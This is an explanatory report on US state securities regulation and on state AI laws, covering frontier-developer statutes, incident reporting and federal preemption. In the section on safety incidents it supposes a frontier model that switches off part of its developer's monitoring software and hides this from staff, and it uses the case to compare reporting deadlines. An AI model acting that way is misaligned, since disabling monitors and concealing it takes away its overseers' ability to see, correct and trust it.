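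NASAA disagrees with both of them about registration. Its brief *Preserve State Registration of Micro-Offerings and Finders* (2025) argues that registration gives investors information and lets examiners find problems before anyone loses money. Enforcement usually comes afterwards, when the money may be gone. NASAA (2026) reports that state regulators obtained more than $259 million in restitution and fines in 2024. Victims reported losing $6.57 billion to investment scams that year, according to the FBI, so even if the two sets of cases matched, the states would have obtained only about 4% of the amount lost. But this does not show that registration prevents fraud, because a gang running a fake crypto platform from abroad would never have registered with a state.

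### What joint enforcement achieved

The best-known example of joint state enforcement began in New York. Eliot Spitzer, the state's attorney general, used a 1921 blue sky law to obtain emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged shares they were recommending to the public. The bank's research helped it win business from the companies its analysts covered. Merrill Lynch settled for $100 million in May 2002.

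Other states then joined through NASAA and divided the remaining investment banks between them. Massachusetts, for instance, took the lead on Credit Suisse First Boston, and Utah on Goldman Sachs. The SEC and the industry's own regulators ran parallel inquiries. In April 2003, ten firms agreed to pay a total of about $1.4 billion and to separate their research from their investment banking.

The arrangement resembled a lead authority in that each bank dealt mainly with one state, and the banks ended up with one set of terms instead of fifty. It worked in a case where every regulator wanted broadly the same result. A state that disagreed could have stayed out and brought its own action, which also gave the banks a reason to settle with everyone at once.

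Later research found mixed effects on analysts' advice. Ohad Kadan and colleagues reported in 2009 that optimistic recommendations had become rarer and more informative, but that recommendations overall had become less informative.

The settlement supports the division of authority that Congress made in 1996. The case depended on the state antifraud powers that the savings clause had preserved, and on New York's willingness to act before the SEC did. It involved no state review of an offering, so it is consistent with Campbell's view of registration.

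### Fraud and capital raising after preemption

No study seems to cleanly measure how much fraud state registration prevented. NASAA's enforcement surveys have often listed private offerings as a leading source of cases, and Rule 506 offerings are the largest category of private offerings. But companies made more than 25,000 Rule 506 offerings in about two years starting in 2008, so many cases would arise even if the rate of fraud were low.

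Research on the original blue sky laws supports the states more clearly. Ashwini Agrawal found in 2013 that after states passed them, companies paid higher dividends, issued more shares and performed better. There was no federal securities regulator at the time, so these findings can show that some investor protection is better than almost none, but not that adding state regulation to federal regulation helps.

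Investment advisers provide a better test, because the 2010 law moved some firms to state supervision and left slightly larger ones with the SEC. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar compared the two groups in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019). Complaints against the advisers that moved to the states rose relative to the others, by 30 to 40% of the usual rate, and the increase was larger where state regulators had fewer resources. Complaints are an imperfect measure of misconduct, but the law decided which advisers moved, so the firms' own choices are less likely to explain the difference. The result undermines the assumption that a nearby regulator is necessarily more effective, and it suggests that state regulators' lack of money was part of the reason complaints rose.

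The SEC's capital-raising figures for 2019 only partly support Campbell. Companies raised about $1 billion under Tier 2 of Regulation A, and less than $50 million under Tier 1, where state review still applied. But they raised roughly $1.5 trillion in private offerings under the main version of Rule 506. If state review had been the only obstacle to small public offerings, companies should have raised far more than $1 billion once it was removed. Campbell had predicted that Tier 2 would disappoint, because its disclosure duties are expensive for a small company.

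### NASAA's position on further preemption

In an April 2025 speech, the SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, a former state regulator, asked whether the threshold dividing advisers between federal and state supervision should change again. The number of advisers registered with the SEC had grown by about 45% since 2012. Raising the threshold would move more of them to state supervision, and the study of the 2010 transfer suggests that this could harm clients unless the states also got more staff.

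Uyeda also suggested an alternative to full preemption, in which a company would register its offering in only one state, such as the one where it has its headquarters. This would remove duplicate reviews and keep one state examiner. It would also bring back the risk that a lenient home state attracts companies while investors elsewhere bear the losses. A minimum standard for the home state's review would reduce that risk.

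NASAA has opposed almost every recent proposal to reduce its members' powers. Between December 2025 and March 2026, it objected to several bills in letters to Congress (NASAA, *Federal Resources*). One bill would have preempted state rules on reselling certain securities outside an exchange (Crowdfund Insider, *NASAA Wants to Stop Non Exchange Secondary Trading Under Reg A*, 2026). In August, NASAA (2026) asked the Senate's banking committee to scrutinise preemption proposals generally. States have also resisted the SEC's plan to exempt some crypto offerings from registration, which they and watchdog groups called dangerous (Law360, *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas*).

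In this dispute NASAA now relies on the 1996 Act. In April 2026 it told Congress that it did not want more power over digital assets and asked lawmakers to keep state authority "consistent with" that law. State regulators fought the Act when it was a bill, but they now value a settled division of authority more than the chance of a better one.

NASAA's strongest historical argument comes from commodities. In 1974 Congress gave a federal agency exclusive authority over commodity trading, and extensive fraud against small investors followed. Congress later restored the states' power to enforce the law, according to Global Relay's *NASAA warns on the Digital Commodity Intermediaries Act*. This is NASAA's own account, and inflation and high commodity prices in the 1970s would have attracted swindlers anyway. The episode is still a useful warning about removing enforcement powers, which Congress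 took care not to do in the 1996 Act.

### NASAA and state AI laws

NASAA took the same position when Congress considered a ten-year federal moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. NASAA (2025) warned in a May letter that the moratorium would expose people to AI-powered scams and stop states from trying out new rules, and it sent a second letter in June. NASAA (2025) welcomed the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. In December, it asked Congress not to enact any such ban (*Urges Congress to Oppose a Federal Ban on State Artificial Intelligence Laws*, 2025).

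The argument about scams is weaker than it looks. Most of the AI cases that NASAA's US members have reported involve "AI washing", in which sellers falsely claim that their trading tools use AI or that AI improves returns. States can prosecute this as ordinary fraud under blue sky laws that don't mention AI. The 2025 moratorium would have exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology, so most of these prosecutions could probably have continued.

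NASAA had a better point about advisers and brokers. Small firms that only the states supervise are starting to use AI to serve clients. The moratorium could have blocked new state rules on this use for a decade, such as a requirement to test software before it recommends investments. The SEC could not easily have filled the gap, because Congress had assigned most of the smaller advisers to the states.

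State securities regulators have so far coordinated on AI mainly through advice. In 2025, a NASAA group of about ten regulators published a guide for state-registered advisers on the risks of using AI and how to comply with existing duties. NASAA also wants state regulators to have full seats on federal task forces against scams. One bill before Congress would create such a task force for AI in financial services, but it does not mention the states.

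## How far do US state AI laws differ?

State laws on frontier developers are now nearly alike, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. Laws on automated decisions still differ considerably, and so do the general AI statutes of Texas and Utah. California's frontier law and the Texas statute took effect on 1 January 2026, but several of the most important laws have yet to start, including New York's, Illinois's and Colorado's, which are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

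The number of state AI laws overstates the burden on companies. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) counts 136 AI-related laws that states had enacted that year, up from 99 in 2024. But 110 of these, or 81%, put no duty on private developers or deployers. Many of those 110 deal with deepfakes or government use of AI. Of the other 26, 16 apply to deployers, mostly in a single field such as health care.

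The table compares eight of the main laws that do put duties on companies, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Frontier developers | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Frontier developers | The same, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general; a state office for registration |
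| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act (January 2027, parts from 2028) | Frontier developers | The same, plus registration and a yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027) | Developers and deployers of automated decision tools | Notice, records, human review | $20,000 per violation | Attorney general |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (in force) | Developers and deployers generally | No AI intended for certain harms | $200,000 per violation that cannot be cured | Attorney general |
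| Utah AI Policy Act (in force) | Businesses that use generative AI with customers | Disclosure, in some situations | $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection |
| California SB 243 (in force) | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclosure, suicide protocol, protection of minors | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Injured users, in court |
| New York's AI companion law (in force) | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclosure, suicide protocol | $15,000 a day | Attorney general |

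### Frontier developers

California acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by evading control, by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act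 that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards but breaks the law if it fails to follow them. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report dangers.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes nearly the same duties on developers. It adds registration every two years and makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly registration and, from 2028, a yearly audit by a third party with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the Act's rules on frameworks and reports, so a company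 with a weak framework could still pass. State officials can ask for the audit report, but the developer may redact it first.

The fines are small for large developers, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. In California and New York, the fines apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but they don't face these fines if they fail to report.

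### Automated decisions and general AI statutes

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems and to assess the systems' impact every year. Legislators moved its start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

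Colorado's new law covers tools that process personal data and "materially influence" important decisions about people. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education among the fields covered. A lawsuit by the developer xAI could still delay the law's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

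Texas takes a different approach, outlined in *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* (Schmidt, 2026). The state forbids anyone to create or use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm, exploit children or violate constitutional rights. A company has a defence if it follows a recognised framework for managing AI risks, and it can test some products for a limited time without facing enforcement.

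Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants, and the software unintentionally rejects older people more often. The Texas statute would not apply, because it requires intent. In Illinois, the employer could be liable under the state's Human Rights Act, which since January 2026 has covered AI that has a discriminatory effect on workers. From January 2027, Colorado will require employers to notify applicants, keep records and provide human review whether or not the software discriminates, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. An employer could obey all three laws, but only by following Colorado's procedures and correcting the software's bias to satisfy Illinois.

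Utah requires much less of companies. Under its 2024 statute, as amended in 2025, a business must tell a customer that they are dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks. Licensed professionals such as doctors must disclose in advance that they are using AI in high-risk interactions.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots simulate a friend or partner. New York and California both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. In New York, operators must also remind all users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. California's law, as passed in 2025, requires the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows are minors. It also requires operators to take measures against showing those users sexually explicit content.

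California and New York impose similar duties but enforce them differently. A Californian harmed by a violation can sue the operator, while New York leaves enforcement to the attorney general. An operator could face many private lawsuits in California over conduct that New York's attorney general might overlook. Jones reported that California enacted several more bills on chatbots and digital replicas in 2026, so this comparison may soon be out of date.

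### Attorneys general as AI regulators

Attorneys general are the main enforcers of six of the eight laws in the table. They usually have broad responsibilities, from consumer fraud to antitrust, and tend to act after a complaint or a suspected violation. Insurance commissioners, by contrast, license companies and examine them regularly.

New York comes closest to having a specialist AI regulator. The new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules, add reporting requirements and fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, though the attorney general still handles the large fines. The office could make New York's requirements differ more from California's without a vote in the legislature. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53, and a state technology department only recommends changes to the law's definitions each year.

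Other exceptions include Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, which enforces that state's disclosure rules, and the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which handles complaints about AI in hiring. California's privacy agency has its own rules on automated decisions, with most duties starting in January 2027. Insurance commissioners supervise insurers' use of AI.

### One safety incident, several reports

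Suppose a developer in San Francisco with $2 billion in revenue sells a frontier model in both California and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers find logs showing that the model switched off part of the company's monitoring software and hid this from staff. The model did this during ordinary use, not in a test designed to provoke deception. If the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, both states treat it as a "critical safety incident", even though nobody was hurt.

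| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | The AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery: 16 March | 72 hours after the company has grounds for a reasonable belief: 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same four items |
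| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours | The same |
| New information later | The company may amend its report | The same |
| Public access | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law |

A company could write one report that satisfies both laws, but it would have to send it to both offices, because neither law accepts a report made to the other state. The simplest course is to file both reports by New York's deadline and amend them as the investigation continues. An urgent call to the police would not replace the New York report, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the wording of California's law suggests the same is true there.

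The company's lawyers may find it harder to decide when each deadline starts to run. California counts from the day the company discovers the incident but does not define discovery. If the engineers had good reason to believe on 1 March that an incident had occurred but confirmed it only on 8 March, New York's deadline would have passed on 4 March, but the company might argue that California's was 23 March.

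New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so New York might have no right to a report about an unreleased model that the company ran only in California. Under both states' definitions of an incident, a company must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) only if the theft leads to injury, death or a catastrophe.

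Illinois will require the company to send a report to two more offices, the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, also within 72 hours. The company would then send much the same text to four offices.

According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three states would accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of some or all of these duties, but on different terms. In California and New York, a federal report could replace the state one, though New York would still require a copy. Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also required independent audits, but meeting that standard would satisfy the whole Illinois Act. No such federal standard existed when Illinois passed its law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points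 to a federal executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary review of new models.

### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, and the two bills differed in important ways. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. California's definitions were wider and may have covered more companies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (October 2025).

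New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, brought the state's bill closer to California's law. She reportedly threatened either to replace the whole bill with California's law or to veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise, and Hochul signed the resulting amendment in March 2026.

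New York's amended Act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law, and defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in almost the same words. Developers' frameworks must cover the same ten topics in the same order. New York also copied California's finding that developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent. The instructions for frameworks differ slightly, since a developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic in California, but must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one in New York.

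New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline but cut its maximum fines by 90%. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists reporting deadlines, whistleblower protection, registration, rulemaking and fines among the remaining differences between the California and New York laws.

Illinois then used the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It took most of its definitions from California and New York, and the 72-hour deadline and the fines from New York. The similarity was deliberate. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that the Illinois law built on the other two to create a state-led national standard. Lawmakers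 estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

Lawyers describe the result differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". The first description seems more accurate for frontier developers. A company covered by one law will almost certainly be covered by the others if it operates in those states, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit.

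The frontier laws may spread further. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Blue sky laws also first spread when other states copied Kansas, but they still ended up with different standards of review. With only three frontier laws, all less than two years old, it is too early to tell whether AI laws will stay more alike than blue sky laws did.

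### Less agreement outside the frontier laws

Broad laws on automated decisions have spread much less easily. Connecticut state senator James Maroney failed twice to pass a comprehensive AI bill and planned a narrower one on employment for 2026, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in '26* (2025). A New York bill that would have required audits of high-risk systems passed one chamber in 2025 and died in the other. Narrow laws seem easier to copy. Legislators in New York, Florida, Massachusetts and Ohio introduced bills similar to a 2025 Illinois law on AI in mental health care.

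Few of these bills become law. In 2025, 9.5% of bills affecting private development or use of AI passed, according to a Future of Privacy Forum report cited by Pluribus News. Legislators introduced even more bills in 2026, ABC News reported, but the number of bills shows little about how similar their wording is. No published study seems to have measured that similarity for state AI laws in general, so the best evidence of convergence is a comparison of three statutes from Democratic-led states. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, so Republicans in other states may support such laws too.

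### Why did states narrow their laws?

States have narrowed several important AI bills, mostly because of vetoes and lobbying. Legislators who fear a veto may weaken a bill even if no company would leave the state. In a race to the bottom, they weaken it because they expect companies to take business elsewhere otherwise.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 was a milder successor, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost, whatever their use, though his veto message also mentioned how many leading AI companies are based in California. Hochul sought changes to New York's law after the technology industry lobbied,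 according to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). In Connecticut, Maroney chose protections "that we can get now".

Industry can also threaten legislators' careers. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, chose Bores as the first candidate it would try to defeat, in his campaign for Congress. The fund's leaders argued that the RAISE Act would handicap the whole country's AI industry. Such a campaign can work in every state at once, so it does not depend on a developer having a more lenient state to move to.

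Colorado offers the best evidence of a state that feared losing business. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry were concerned that the 2024 law would lead companies to avoid the state. The threat was plausible because companies could stop offering some services in Colorado, although moving their headquarters would not exempt them from a law that protected people in the state. Colorado has less than 2% of the US population, so a company would give up far less by leaving it than by leaving California.

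But fear of losing companies was probably one reason among several for the change, and the industry's warnings do not show that it decided the outcome. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in federal pressure on states and the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act. Polis had already supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, called it "pretty aggressive" and said he had been a little ahead of his time.

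Frontier developers have less reason to relocate, because California, New York and Illinois can apply their laws to a developer wherever it has its headquarters. CCIA, the trade association for which Jones writes, still urged California and New York not to pass measures that would "propel innovation elsewhere". Both states passed their laws, and Illinois then went further with the audit. In a race to the bottom, a later state would probably undercut the earlier ones.

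The shared text may still be too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check developers' compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The Illinois audit answers part of this criticism, but only from 2028. New York adopted California's definitions and cut its own fines, which made its law more consistent with California's but also a weaker deterrent.

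### What does a patchwork cost?

Reliable estimates of what differing AI laws cost companies are hard to find. Jones warns of higher costs but gives no figure. Latham & Watkins forecasts modest adjustments. That is also only a judgement, but a useful one, because a law firm that sells compliance advice has little reason to understate the work involved.

In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), Daniel Castro, Luke Dascoli and Gillian Diebold of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that if all 50 states passed privacy laws, companies would pay between $98 billion and $112 billion a year to comply with the laws of states other than their own. The estimate depends heavily on how many states have laws and how many companies those laws cover. It does not carry over to frontier AI, where three states have laws and only a few companies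 are large enough to face the main duties.

Any such estimate depends heavily on how much work we assume a company must repeat for each state. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer spends $5 million a year on its framework, model reports and incident monitoring. It also spends $100,000 on filings in each of three states and $2 million on the Illinois audit.

| Assumption | Yearly cost |
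|---|---|
| The developer repeats all the common work in each state | $17.3 million |
| It does the common work once for all three states | $7.3 million |
| One federal law replaces the state laws and keeps the audit | $7.1 million |
| One federal law replaces the state laws and drops the audit | $5.1 million |

If the work is shared, the patchwork costs only $200,000 a year, for two extra sets of filings. A federal law without audits would save $2.2 million, but $2 million of that would come from dropping the audits. An estimate that compares state laws with a weaker federal law, or with no law, therefore combines the cost of fragmentation with the cost of regulation.

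Differences between state laws probably cost companies more when the laws cover automated decisions. These laws have less wording in common, and they apply to many ordinary employers, landlords and lenders, some of which have no legal department. Frequent changes add to the cost. A company that prepared early for Colorado's yearly impact assessments spent money on a duty that never took effect. Schmidt similarly argues that federal pressure may make companies hesitate to invest in compliance systems that a court or Congress could soon make irrelevant.

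### Are the states running useful experiments?

Supporters of state laws argue that states can try out rules before Congress chooses one. Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the New York Senate's technology committee, told Pluribus News that states could be "idea beds" for federal legislation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong and late ones may come after serious harm. It describes SB 53 as meant to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that can inform later policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

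Nobody seems to have put a dollar value on these benefits. Preventing one catastrophe of the size the frontier laws describe, with $1 billion in damage, would save more than the developer in the example would spend on compliance in a century. But weighing that saving against the costs requires an estimate of how much the laws reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and no such estimate exists.

The effects of the frontier laws' different rules will also be hard to compare, because the same few developers operate in all three states. To learn whether a 72-hour deadline works better than a 15-day one, a researcher would want to compare companies under each rule, but these developers will probably file everywhere by the earliest deadline. Illinois's audits will cover most of them too, leaving few unaudited developers for comparison. Researchers could still compare the same developers before and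 after audits begin.

Automated decisions would suit experiments better, because an employer can follow different procedures in different states. Colorado's first law could have shown whether yearly impact assessments reduce discrimination, but the state repealed it before anyone had to carry one out.

The first official evidence on frontier AI should come from states' summaries of the incidents they have reviewed. Starting in January 2027, California must publish these summaries every year. New York's are due from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029.

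## Can the federal government override state AI laws?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but by the end of November 2026 it had not passed one. President Trump has instead used an executive order, a threat to withhold broadband money and direct pressure on state legislators. None of these can override a state law, though the pressure probably helped stop at least one bill.

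### How a statute displaces state law

Under express preemption, Congress writes into a statute which state laws it overrides. Disputes are then about what the wording covers. For example, a federal ban on state laws about developing AI models would override a state rule on training data, but not one on how hospitals use a model. It might or might not override a state requirement to publish a safety report before releasing a model.

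Courts can also infer preemption when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal rules. This is called field preemption. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety, but it still let California block new reactors because the state had given economic reasons. No federal statute regulates AI models thoroughly enough to support a field preemption argument.

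Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal rule had let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Court rejected a lawsuit that blamed Honda for not fitting an airbag, because a duty to fit one would have removed that choice. A federal AI law that deliberately let developers choose their own safeguards could displace a state law that required particular ones.

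A moratorium without federal rules to replace the state laws raises a separate problem, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting for this reason. Congress can avoid the problem by giving companies a right to operate free of state rules, as it did for airline fares in 1978. A court would probably read an AI moratorium as giving developers such a right, but a law that forbade legislatures to pass bills would be more vulnerable than one that protected developers from enforcement.

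### What agencies, money and lawsuits can do

A federal agency can override state law with a binding rule only if Congress has given it the power to make that rule. An agency's opinion that state law obstructs federal policy counts for much less. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's statement that its approval of a drug label barred patients' claims under state law.

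Congress can also pay states to change their laws. In 1987 the Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. In 2012 the Court decided that threatening to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money was coercive. A funding condition does not override state law, because a state can keep its law by giving up the money. Federal officials can add only the conditions that Congress has authorized by statute.

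Finally, the federal government or a company can ask a court to strike down a state law. One argument is that the law violates the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses, or from burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made this argument harder to win. California forbids the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Court held that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects conduct elsewhere. It also rejected, by five votes to four, the claim that the law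 placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce. But the five did not agree on their reasons, and most of the justices kept the balancing test.

California's frontier law looks fairly safe under this ruling. The law treats developers from other states the same as those in California, and its reports and safety frameworks cost little compared with a large developer's revenue. A law that prescribed how to train a model sold nationwide would be easier to challenge, because the developer could not easily train a separate model for other states.

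Companies can also argue that being required to publish something violates their freedom of speech. A ruling on that ground could also block a similar federal requirement, because the First Amendment binds Congress too. Lawsuits challenge one law at a time, so a victory over Colorado would leave New York's law in force.

### Why an executive order cannot preempt by itself

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties are supreme over state law, but the president's instructions are not. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts follow an international ruling, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Bush that power. A president can sometimes preempt state law under a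 power delegated by Congress, but Congress has not delegated any power to preempt state AI laws.

Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, has made this objection to each of Trump's moves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The objection is sound on preemption, but the president can still order officials to sue states and can ask Congress to act.

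### Two failures in Congress, then an order

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but the bill may contain only provisions that affect spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition for states to receive broadband money. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

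*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote a clear rejection of the moratorium but sees lasting pressure to centralise authority. The second point matters more because the margin overstates opposition to the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it after the compromise had failed.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn. On 17 November, reports emerged that they might attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump backed the idea the next day, claiming that state overregulation threatened economic growth (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress left the provision out of the bill.

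On 11 December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and directed the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband programme money left over after they had paid for their networks. The White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

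### What has the order produced?

The order has produced little that a court could enforce. ABC News reported that by mid-June 2026 the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from any state over its AI laws. A state that lost broadband money would have a good case, because Congress created the programme in 2021 to extend internet access and attached no condition about AI.

The order also called for a proposed federal law. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework recommending that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC said the same day that the framework offered little protection. The framework has no legal force.

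On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about AI. Its theory, which Trump's order had suggested, is that if a state makes a developer change accurate outputs to avoid a discriminatory result, the developer may have to deceive its users, which federal law forbids. Under the proposed statement, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

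The theory has several weaknesses. A policy statement explains how the agency reads the law but binds nobody, and *Wyeth* suggests that courts need not give it much weight. The FTC did ask for comments, which the drug regulator in *Wyeth* had not done. But it would also have to show that Colorado required deception, and an employer can correct a biased ranking of job applicants without lying to anyone. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

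### The lawsuits over Colorado's Act

Colorado's 2024 Act was the most likely test of the federal government's legal theories, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast reports that the developer xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the Act, but ABC News reported in June that it had found no sign of the administration going to court against a state AI law. The reports may differ because the department joined xAI's case instead of starting its own.

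A ruling on the old Act would now have limited value. Its replacement does not require developers to change what their models produce, so the FTC's theory about altered outputs hardly applies to it.

The administration may still have got some of what it wanted. Colorado dropped the most demanding duties in its AI Act while the threat of litigation remained. But the state's legislators and governor already had doubts about the Act, so the lawsuits were probably only one of several reasons.

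### Did threats change state bills?

Utah offers the clearest evidence that they did. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a frontier AI bill (HB 286) with much the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans, as well as child protection plans for popular chatbots, and to report safety incidents to a state office by the same deadline as in California. It would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

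In a letter to the majority leader of Utah's Senate on 12 February 2026, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure, although most AI bills fail anyway. Republican voters evidently did not hold the bill against Fiefia, who defeated a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

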